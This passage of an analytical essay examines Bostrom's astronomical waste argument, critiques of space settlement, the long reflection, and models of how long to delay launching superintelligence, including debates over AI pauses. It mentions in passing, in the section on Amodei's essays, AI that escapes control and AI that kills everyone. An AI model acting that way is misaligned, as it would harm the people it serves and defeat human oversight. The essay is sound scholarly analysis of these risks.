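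| The sum of future welfare | Tsiolkovsky, on behalf of atoms | Makes it the central premise |

These reasons support different goals. A few well-separated settlements might satisfy someone who wants insurance, and a billionth galaxy would add little protection. Someone who wants to spread mind for its own sake might welcome a galaxy of conscious but miserable machines, which Bostrom would regard as a disaster.

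### Would expansion make humanity safer?

Deudney (2020) argues in *Dark skies* that expanding into space makes humanity less safe, contrary to what enthusiasts believe. He thinks the most consequential use of space so far, as a route for long-range missiles, has made nuclear war more likely. Later technologies could be worse, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

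Independent colonies would add rivals as well as weapons. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) reports Deudney's argument that a government on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI. Deudney also thinks space is more likely to bring total surveillance than freedom. A closed habitat would certainly suit a tyrant who controlled its air supply. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, he concludes that people should not settle space at all, or should wait at least several centuries while they learn to behave better.

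Whether settlements protect one another depends on how far a disaster can spread. Suppose humanity lives in five settlements, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in any century. If disasters stay local, the chance that all five suffer one in the same century is one in 100,000. If a disaster in any settlement destroys all the others too, the chance of extinction in a given century is 41 per cent, four times as high as with a single settlement. Musk's case assumes that disasters mostly stay local, while Deudney's assumes that they usually spread to every settlement.

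Deudney's concern is most convincing within the solar system, where weapons could travel between settlements in months or years. It is less convincing for distant stars, since an attack would take centuries or more and the defenders might see it coming. But humanity cannot reach those stars without first building up industry in the solar system.

Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), by a self-described adversary, praises Deudney for describing his opponents' views accurately but says he gives little reason to expect better results from his own policies. Fenwick mentions Deudney's suggestion that we see no aliens because they either expanded and destroyed themselves or saw the danger and stayed at home. This would have to be true of nearly every civilisation. A simpler possibility is that there are no others nearby.

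Deudney's preferred delay fits surprisingly well with Bostrom's ranking, though giving up settlement permanently would not. If the only loss from waiting is galaxies receding out of reach, a 300-year delay would lose about one part in 17 million of the future, so even a very small gain in safety would justify it. The case for waiting is much weaker if people on Earth face a steady danger and settling space would end it.

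The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who in 2002 estimated how much would be lost by delaying space settlement, has since written a combative defence of settlement. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) answers arguments like Deudney's from the philosopher Émile Torres and the ethicist Marko Kovic, though he does not discuss Deudney. Torres had warned of future weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković replies that there is no sign such weapons are physically possible, whereas humanity already has weapons that could devastate its only planet. This is a good reply to the warning about galaxies, but it does not address the fear of war between planets.

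He also asks how long a delay would be long enough, since the Earth will always have some problems. He compares waiting to settle space with putting off action on climate change, which leaves later generations to do the work. The comparison holds if settlement reduces the risk of extinction, which he assumes and Deudney denies. In principle, we can decide how long to wait by weighing the gains from preparation against the risks of waiting, as with any other dangerous step.

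His reply on suffering is weaker. He says the worry about spreading misery through space depends on negative utilitarianism, the minority view that reducing suffering matters most. But settlement would also be bad on the total view if the settlers' suffering outweighed their happiness.

### Whose interests does the idea serve?

In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces their argument that the shared outlook behind the pursuit of human-level AI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, they also claim that this outlook lets people use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

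The historical charge has some basis. Globaia points out that the biologist Julian Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Tsiolkovsky's plan to stop the imperfect from reproducing was eugenic. Bernal imagined scientists and experts, perhaps a tenth of the population, splitting off and colonising space. The rest might live on Earth in a "human zoo" so well managed that they would not know they were being studied.

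A resemblance between two writers doesn't show that one influenced the other, as Siddiqi found with Fedorov and the Soviet rocket enthusiasts. The cosmism in TESCREAL is mainly a modern movement, associated with Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label does identify a real social network, at least among the extropians and the people they influenced, but it is a poor guide to what each member believes. Members' writings include both demands for boundless expansion and Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed.

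The publisher's description of *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker, says that Silicon Valley's obsession with limitless growth is about "oligarchic power, not preparing for the future". Becker told Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025) that wealthy founders know no more about the future than anyone else. According to Publishers Weekly's *More Everything Forever*, he also argues that fixing the Earth will always be the better option because Mars is cold, has low gravity and lacks oxygen.

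Becker's point about Mars is a strong objection to treating it as a refuge any time soon. It has little bearing on what people could build over thousands of years, and Ćirković replies that settlers could live in artificial habitats instead. As for present interests, the owner of a rocket company plainly gains if people believe that humanity must leave the Earth quickly. Bostrom's first step alone would suit such an owner, but his second would not, because he argues there for accepting long delays for the sake of safety.

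### What can an origin show?

Ćirković objects to criticism by association. He cites, among others, the anthropologist John Traphagan, who wrote that the assumptions behind space settlement come from wealthy elites in countries with a colonial past. Ćirković is right that the origin of these assumptions does not make them false, but he undermines his objection by attributing his opponents' views to jealousy, laziness and something like the trauma of birth.

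The history of an idea can affect how much weight we give it. Agreement among five researchers that a civilisation would want to fill the cosmos is some evidence if they reached that conclusion independently, but it is worth little more than one opinion if they all absorbed the idea from the same mailing list. The history also shows which questions people in that circle were unlikely to ask, such as whether a society might be content with a single star.

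Where an idea came from matters less when we can check it directly, as we can with Bernal's figure for wasted sunlight. The claim that it is good to create more happy people is harder to check, because the evidence for it consists partly of intuitions, which a religious or expansionist culture may have helped shape. Anyone who accepts that claim only because everyone around them does has reason to reconsider it.

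But the same doubt applies to opposing intuitions. Humans evolved in small groups, which could explain why people a million years from now seem to matter so little to us. To refute Bostrom's premise, a critic has to show what is wrong with the total view itself, for example by defending a person-affecting view against objections.

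## Are unused stars a loss to anyone?

Bostrom opens his 2003 paper with suns heating "empty rooms" while "our great common endowment of negentropy" runs down. These phrases suggest an owner and a purpose, since people build rooms to use them and an endowment belongs to whoever received it. The word "waste" has similar associations. A restaurant that throws away good food paid for it and cooked it for people to eat, and a hungry person could have had it. As far as we know, nobody owns an unsettled galaxy or made it for a purpose, and nobody there is deprived of anything.

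The astronomical waste argument relies only on the claim that an outcome with more good lives is better than one with fewer. Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss as an opportunity cost, meaning what we give up by not taking the best alternative. A farmer who leaves a field unplanted forgoes a harvest even if no one goes hungry. On the total view, a universe of lifeless stars is likewise worse than one with happy people living around them, even though no one has lost anything.

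The word "waste" makes the argument more persuasive without changing the arithmetic, because waste sounds bad by definition. Anyone who says that a star is going to waste has already assumed that someone should use it. The claim that it would be better if more happy people existed is more obviously open to dispute.

### Does "better" mean "we ought"?

Even if more good lives would make the world better, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to create them. The world might be better if a couple had a fourth child who would be happy, but few people think the couple does wrong by stopping at three. Utilitarians derive this duty by adding the premise that we ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome. Many other moral theories reject this premise. They leave people free to pursue their own projects, and they forbid some acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when the results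 would be better.

Bostrom claims that people who are not utilitarians should also strongly oppose astronomical waste. But the alternatives he discusses, such as valuing noble character or beauty, are views about what is good rather than about what we must do. He accepts that whether someone who adds other moral principles to utilitarianism will reach his conclusion depends on those principles.

A weaker premise still supports part of the argument. Nearly everyone agrees that we have some reason to do a great deal of good when it takes little sacrifice. If it is better for more good lives to exist, humanity has a reason to keep the possibility of settlement open and to devote some resources to protecting it. This conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's, which is that standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on reducing existential risk.

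### Who is the victim?

Someone who never exists loses nothing, unlike a person who dies young and so loses the rest of their life. We therefore seem to wrong nobody by not creating people, however many a star could support.

The best reply is that a choice can be bad without a victim. Bostrom notes that almost anything we do changes which people will exist later, for example by affecting which sperm fertilises which egg. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that leaves the world poor and polluted in 2300. Under a cleaner policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people who live in that polluted world would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, yet most people would still say the government chose badly.

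This gives us a reason to prefer happier people to less happy people who would exist in their place, but it does not show that adding extra people is good, which the waste argument also needs. Defenders of the total view can add that a possible child's misery is a reason not to conceive it, so a possible child's happiness should be a reason in favour. Critics answer that the miserable child would exist and could complain, but if nobody conceives the happy child, there is no one to complain. The critics' position is coherent, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

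People who think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone still have reason to prevent extinction. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He considered this comparable to world poverty or disease, so very important but not overriding. But he also thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1 per cent chance that some of those people would live to enjoy a settled universe. If they would gain a billion years each, a 1 per cent chance is worth 10 million years per person, or 250,000 times the 40 years.

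On a person-affecting view, this makes safety far more important, but also makes speed more important. Roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so each year of delay would lose about that share of the possible beneficiaries. A 1 per cent proportional gain in the chance of survival would then justify a delay of only about 16 months.

### Containers and sacrifices

The philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarians treat people like cups, valuing the contents but not the cup. If only the total matters, replacing a happy person with another equally happy one makes no difference. On Newberry's figures, sunlight could support 10,000 times as many digital people as biological ones. If the digital people would be as happy as we are, the total view seems to favour giving them our sunlight, even though we would die out.

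One reply is that well-being matters because it is good for the people who have it. A rescuer who saves two strangers instead of one does not treat any of them as a container for well-being. But the strangers already exist, and it is less clear how we could create someone for their own sake.

A better reply combines the total view of outcomes with individual rights. We can believe that more happy lives make the world better and also that nobody may kill or displace people to make room for happier ones. Settling a lifeless galaxy displaces no one, so the container objection is weak there. It is much stronger against sacrificing people alive now to bring settlement closer.

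The arithmetic does seem to support such sacrifices. If the future holds an expected 10²⁴ lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a one-in-a-billion improvement in its prospects is worth 10¹⁵ lives. That is more than 100,000 times the world's population, so such an improvement would justify almost any hardship, and perhaps almost any crime.

Utilitarians can reply that extreme sacrifices usually defeat their purpose. A society that impoverished its people for the sake of safety would probably become less stable and worse at research. Someone who believes that an atrocity would slightly improve humanity's prospects is much more likely to be wrong than right. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't rule out that a terrible sacrifice might sometimes work.

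A more secure reply is to limit what morality can require. The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan argue that a "livable" social ethic cannot demand what is impossible, what conflicts with human psychology, or the kind of sacrifice that belongs to private religious or political commitment (Elvis and Milligan 2019, *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*). Suppose a society therefore spent at most 1 per cent of its income on the distant future. Under Bostrom's ranking, it should still spend that money on safety before speed, but the ranking would not govern the other 99 per cent. A strict utilitarian cannot accept this limit as a matter of principle.

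### What are lifeless worlds worth?

In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986) rejected the "bias that only habitable places are good ones" and that all others are "empty wastes". He wrote that we do not condemn a rock for failing to be a tree, and that we should not condemn Mars for failing to be the Earth.

Rolston thinks that nature is creative even where there is no life. Gravity, heat and chance produce an enormous variety of planets, moons and rings, each with its own history. He calls the distinctive results "formed integrity" and argues that we ought to preserve them. He would protect places that:

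- are distinctive enough to deserve a proper name
- are extreme or rare
- record an eventful history
- are still active or might become so
- are beautiful
- would change how people see the world.

Jupiter's moon Callisto still has craters from a bombardment four billion years ago. On our own Moon, Rolston might let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the plain of Mare Imbrium, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest. He thinks ordinary meteoroids and dust clouds have too little formed integrity to need particular respect.

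Several of these reasons seem to need people to admire or learn from the places. If they do, we could preserve the best examples and settle the rest. Rolston expects this objection and answers that nature's creativity was real and valuable before anyone arrived to notice it.

Even if Rolston is right, most of the waste argument still holds. Suppose an untouched star system is worth 1 per cent as much as a settled one. Settling it then adds 99 per cent of the value Bostrom would have expected. His conclusion would be reversed only if the system were worth more untouched than settled, and Rolston allows that we may value Mars less than the Earth. Rolston also counts human creativity among the things that deserve respect, and says that this permits exploring and even exploiting space.

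Some conservationists go further and want to shield planets and moons from any influence from Earth, including robots, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). They cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as precedents, and want to act before later generations have the technology to do more damage.

### How much could we leave alone?

Elvis and Milligan propose that humanity use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material, not counting the sun, as long as economic growth remains exponential. People could still visit and study the other seven-eighths, but not treat it as a resource.

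Their reason is mainly prudence. At a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year, roughly that of iron use since the Industrial Revolution, consumption doubles every 20 years. An economy that had used one-eighth of its resources would have used a quarter after 20 years, half after 40 and all of them after 60. Elvis and Milligan think people are bad at noticing such limits until the last few doublings, so they want a rule that leaves enough time to stop. A stricter limit, such as one-sixteenth, would depend on longer forecasts, in which small errors about growth matter more.

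They argue that the rule would not be very restrictive. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves, and would last about 400 years at that growth rate. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but this would add only about 60 years.

Bostrom's argument would be almost as strong if the rule applied only to our solar system, which is one of perhaps 10²² star systems within reach. The rule might complicate the launch, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses half of Mercury, four times what the rule allows for that planet. Elvis and Milligan would permit using that much of Mercury if people left enough alone elsewhere.

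The loss is much greater if people set aside a share of all the reachable galaxies. The table's figures are based on the assumption that value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled. With diminishing returns, the losses would be smaller.

| What people leave alone | Share of the future's value lost | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 1 part in 20 billion | 3 months |
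| One galaxy in a million | 1 part in a million | 5,000 years |
| One galaxy in a hundred | 1% | 50 million years |
| Seven-eighths of all galaxies | 87.5% | about 12 billion years |

On the total view, a seven-eighths reserve would therefore be an enormous loss. But it would leave more than 2 billion galaxies to settle, and safety would still come before speed, because the losses from delay and extinction would both be an eighth as large. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds 200 million expected lives. With the reserve, it would still add 25 million.

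Some places may already have life. Elvis and Milligan say they would need almost fictionally extreme reasons to sacrifice the only known remnant of alien life for a resource. Microbes probably feel nothing, so on the total view they matter only for what they could teach us or might become. Still, protecting them could mean giving up very little. If one star system in a million has life and settlers avoid those systems, the loss equals that from a 5,000-year delay.

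Settlers might also prevent intelligent life from evolving on a planet that has none yet. Anyone who thinks possible people have no claim on us should say the same about these possible natives. Someone who holds the total view must count both groups, but will usually favour the settlers, because most stars left alone will probably never produce intelligent life.

Our own descendants may have the best claim to decide what happens to the galaxies. Waiting reduces their options, but only by about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies each year. Settling too early could reduce their options far more, since nobody could easily recall the ships or undo what the settlers had built.

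### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity stop to decide what it wants before making such irreversible choices. *What is existential security?* sets out his plan, in which humanity first achieves lasting safety, then works out what kind of future would be best, and only then tries to create it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection.

In passages from his book in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord explains that the aim is a final answer about the best future, or at least the answer that people would reach through an ideal process of reflection. If people couldn't resolve some disagreements, they would look for the best compromise between the remaining views. Ord guesses that this process would be worth "centuries (or more)", while others have suggested thousands or even millions of years.

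Ord argues that what matters is the share of the future lost to delay, though he acknowledges that the thought of whole galaxies slipping away might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". At one part in 5 billion a year, we would lose one part in 500,000 of the future by spending 10,000 years on reflection, which would be worthwhile if it made the future better by more than that. Past societies confidently defended slavery, so it would be surprising if our own moral errors were too small to justify the delay.

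However, taking time to reflect loses little only once humanity is safe. If the risk of extinction were still 1 per cent per century, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the whole plan. In extracts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might also grow used to a static society, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever.

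That danger could easily outweigh the loss from delay. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck for ever carries an expected loss 500 times as large as the galaxies lost in 10,000 years. A commenter replies that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people may be well suited to a static world. But that does little to ease the worry that they would never leave it.

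Postponing only launches to other stars, while letting the rest of life change freely, would avoid some of these problems. Hanson accepts that people may be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But a ban on launches would still need worldwide enforcement, and it would not stop people's values from drifting in the meantime.

The reflection would also have to start under some political order. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that the order needed to make humanity safe is just the kind of thing people are supposed to reflect on first. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that enthusiasts for reflection might exclude less reflective people, and asks how anyone could know that the process was complete. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether a shortage of time to think is humanity's main problem. These are good reasons to keep early decisions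 as reversible as possible, but rushing to settle the stars would not avoid any of these difficulties.

### Would more life mean more suffering?

Bostrom relies on the common belief that most human lives are worth living. That belief does not cover the animals settlers might farm or the digital minds they might put to work. These animals and minds could greatly outnumber the settlers, and if they suffered enough, delaying settlement would prevent harm.

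Suppose that expansion will turn out either well or badly, and that the bad outcome would be as bad as the good one would be good. Expansion then has positive expected value only if the chance of the good outcome is above 50 per cent. If the bad outcome would be ten times as bad, that chance must be above 91 per cent.

Nobody knows what the chance is. People generally use their power to improve their own lives, which is a reason for hope, but factory farming shows that they may do so while greatly harming others. A long reflection could help, because people who concluded that expansion would do more harm than good could decide against it. It would offer no protection, though, if control of the ships passed to people who had never taken part in it or did not care about its conclusions.

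## What does the argument imply for the pace of AI development?

In 2003, Bostrom acknowledged that people who hold a person-affecting view must weigh speed against safety, because some people alive now will die while they wait for new technology. The debate is now about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If it cured ageing, everyone alive when it arrived might live for centuries, but anyone who died the year before would not benefit.

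In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this person-affecting view implies. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette, a popular comparison that he rejects.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not withdraw Bostrom's 2003 conclusion. He leaves the view that includes future generations for later work, which "might never get done", according to a note at the top of the LessWrong version.

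### How much risk would a longer life justify?

The simplest choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

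(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or, rearranged, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, about 97 per cent. At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, even though everybody would almost certainly die at once.

His general formula also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life became both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the limit would be 33 per cent.

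These limits are little help in deciding what to do now, because hardly anyone has to choose between developing AI now and never developing it. If a few years of research would halve the risk from AI, someone with decades left to live should prefer to wait.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's timing model has the same form as the earlier one for dangerous steps, with ordinary death in place of extinction as the cost of waiting. Safety research reduces the risk of a launch at a steady rate r, and people should wait until that risk has fallen to

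P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives some of his waiting times, with the risk at which waiting stops worked out from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Waiting stops at a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
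| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research progresses very quickly, a short delay is enough for the danger to pass. If it progresses very slowly, waiting gains little while people keep dying. The argument supports the longest delays when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace.

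The length of the new lives hardly affects when to stop waiting. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and successful patients live for 1,400 years, waiting should stop when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. If they live for ever, it should stop at 19.2 per cent. When the benefit is very large, its size no longer affects the decision, which depends only on the chance of obtaining it, much as the value of the future cancels out on the total view.

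Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually lengthens the best wait before launch, because centuries of extra life then count for less against the danger of dying soon. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model without discounting is to launch at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again, and when the improvement is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner.

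Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, as most of us would. The best waits are somewhat longer for them. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait.

One of Bostrom's inputs exaggerates the need for haste. It treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a constant risk of death, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. The actual rate is lower because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. At 0.75 per cent, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. The right wait lies between these two figures, because the death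 rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months and 25 per cent for the following year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent, and eventually to 2 per cent.

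In one scenario, AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and safety work reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year until AGI exists. The best policy in the model is then to pause for 1.3 years before release, by which time the risk is about 20 per cent. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best policy would be to build it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent.

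Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the burst of safety progress that he expects once AGI exists. He assumes that the first three or four months of work with the real system reduce the risk as much as seven years of earlier work, but nobody can measure these rates before such a system exists. If the burst turned out to be small, people who had rushed to build AGI would have given up years of useful preparation for little in return.

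### What a year costs on each view

On the person-affecting view, at today's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 0.75 per cent of its present level, for example from 80 per cent to 80.6 per cent. On the total view, if the only loss from delay is that galaxies recede out of reach, the chance has to rise by only 2 parts in 10 billion, an increase nearly 40 million times smaller.

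The best waiting times differ much less. The next table applies the two timing models to a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The first two rows are based on the person-affecting view and the others on the total view.

| What people lose by waiting | Loss per year | Waiting stops at a risk of | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
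| Lives of people now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 20 years |
| The whole future, at a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Only the receding galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 in 500 million | 184 years |

Someone who holds the total view and thinks that humanity faces other dangers in the meantime should wait perhaps two to four times as long as someone who cares only about the living. The difference is a matter of decades rather than millions of years. They differ more in the risk they would accept at the end. Bostrom's patients would go ahead with a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

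The policy of hurrying to AGI is not justified on the total view. In the five-year scenario, arriving early means launching with a 74 per cent chance of survival instead of 80. Avoiding that reduction would be worth a delay of some 400 million years if receding galaxies were the only loss from waiting. Even with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the five years of preparation would be well worthwhile.

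### What do critics object to?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the attitude behind Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He expects readers to take the paper as support for rushing ahead, and he accuses Bostrom of having an excuse ready if anyone protests, namely that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially if the other may come too late.

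In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall view. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics, or as one group in a moral parliament, and thinks it helps to study the parts separately. One commenter expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

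Studying one moral view at a time is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom's earlier papers did so for the total view. The paper itself says that it does not imply any particular policy, but a reader who remembers only its surgery analogy and slogan will take away a recommendation that the analysis does not support.

Häggström also objects that the model is based on years of good life rather than on what people say they want. He expects that the average person, offered a thousand-year life at a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe, would be baffled by the question. This seems a reasonable guess, but he cites no survey. He argues that anyone about to take such a gamble needs informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

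Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from a commenter by saying that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can help inform it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point, because a few companies and governments could perform this operation on eight billion patients who never agreed to it.

Another commenter put the 97 per cent figure more harshly. In a footnote, Bostrom lets his probability of doom stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as definitely killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet it would leave about 250 million people to carry on, so anyone who cares even slightly about later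 generations should think the first one is worse.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He is right about what the model can show. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. These are reasons to object to the lottery, but they don't make the gamble less objectionable.

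The objection about later generations is stronger because it does not depend on the total view. People alive now have preferences about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers their concern for relatives and finds that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this calculation includes only people who are already alive.

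People disagree about how much people today care about those not yet born. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter doubts that they care much, citing falling birth rates and how little people sacrifice to address climate change. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. Others reply that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead.

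Even modest concern for future generations would change the result a good deal. One commenter suggested testing the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of nearly 20 years instead of nine. The longer wait reduces life expectancy from about 910 years to 820, and the risk of killing everyone from 19 per cent to 6.

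Better medicine could also reduce the conflict between speed and safety. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that will cut age-related deaths by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then harm people alive today less than waiting ten years would without the treatments. He treats this only as a variation on the main model. Several commenters thought he should have estimated how likely such treatments are, since his case for haste is much weaker if ordinary research can lengthen lives.

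### Who argues from cosmic stakes?

Most of the well-known arguments about the pace of AI depend little on whether there are other galaxies to settle. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, come closest to Bostrom's case for speed. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and a co-author describe a "will of the universe" that favours civilisations able to capture more and more energy. They claim no special loyalty to biological life, and they want to increase intelligence and energy use, whereas Bostrom counted good lives.

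Cosmic stakes are a poor reason to hurry AI development, since on that scale even a tiny gain in safety outweighs a ten-year delay. Accelerationists therefore need to show on other grounds that going faster makes humanity safer, or at least no less safe.

Other enthusiasts argue from health and growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that it is a form of murder to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. This is the person-affecting case for speed, but unlike Bostrom, Andreessen does not allow for the chance that the AI kills the people it was meant to save.

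On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom reports that they want a treaty of unlimited duration covering computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Someone who shared their view of the danger would want to stop even if they cared only about people now alive. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, launching it fails even Bostrom's simplest test, which rules out a launch when the risk is above 97 per cent.

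Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for both speed and caution for reasons that don't depend on settling space. Häggström describes his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a vision of a century's scientific progress in a decade, and *The Adolescence of Technology* as its darker counterpart. The later essay covers misuse, the concentration of power, lost jobs and AI that escapes control, but Amodei still insists on pushing ahead. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally.

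Governments that rush AI development because they fear a rival are also thinking about the next few decades. Their decisions have astronomical stakes only if those decisions change the probability of an existential catastrophe, and in that case the argument for safety applies even if nobody involved has heard of it.

### When would a pause lower the risk?

On the total view, a pause in AI development loses little value, but it can still make things worse. Suppose that launching AGI now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that safety work cuts the risk by a twentieth each year. A ten-year pause would lower it to 12 per cent. If safety researchers could do nothing useful during those years, or lost their funding because the danger seemed to have passed, the risk would still be 20 per cent.

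Pausing AI development could even increase the risk. Bostrom warns that if companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends. The world would also have had less practice at living with weaker systems. During the pause, people would remain exposed to existing AI and to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on its timing. Pausing too early may achieve little and leave people unwilling to try again. If Bostrom is right about the burst of safety progress, a pause would be most valuable just after AGI exists. That may also be the hardest time to pause, since whoever released the system first could make a fortune.

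A pause by careful developers also helps only if less careful ones do not take their place. If a careless rival in the example would launch at a 30 per cent risk, the pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 44 per cent. Bostrom thinks a leading company could fairly safely use its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he puts present leads at only a few months.

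A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom fears it might exempt military projects, which would shift the work to organisations that are more secretive and more interested in destructive uses. A worldwide ban with effective inspection would avoid this, though enforcing it might require a powerful and perhaps oppressive authority. He sees more promise in limited agreements. For instance, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

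People must also be able to end the pause. Bostrom worries that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban, either because the public comes to hate the technology or because those in charge always prefer to wait a little longer. If they are never very old or very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to delay. On the total view, a permanent ban could lose most of the future's value if humanity needs advanced AI to become safe or to settle the stars. In the ten-year example, if a permanent ban would lose everything, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 9 per cent.

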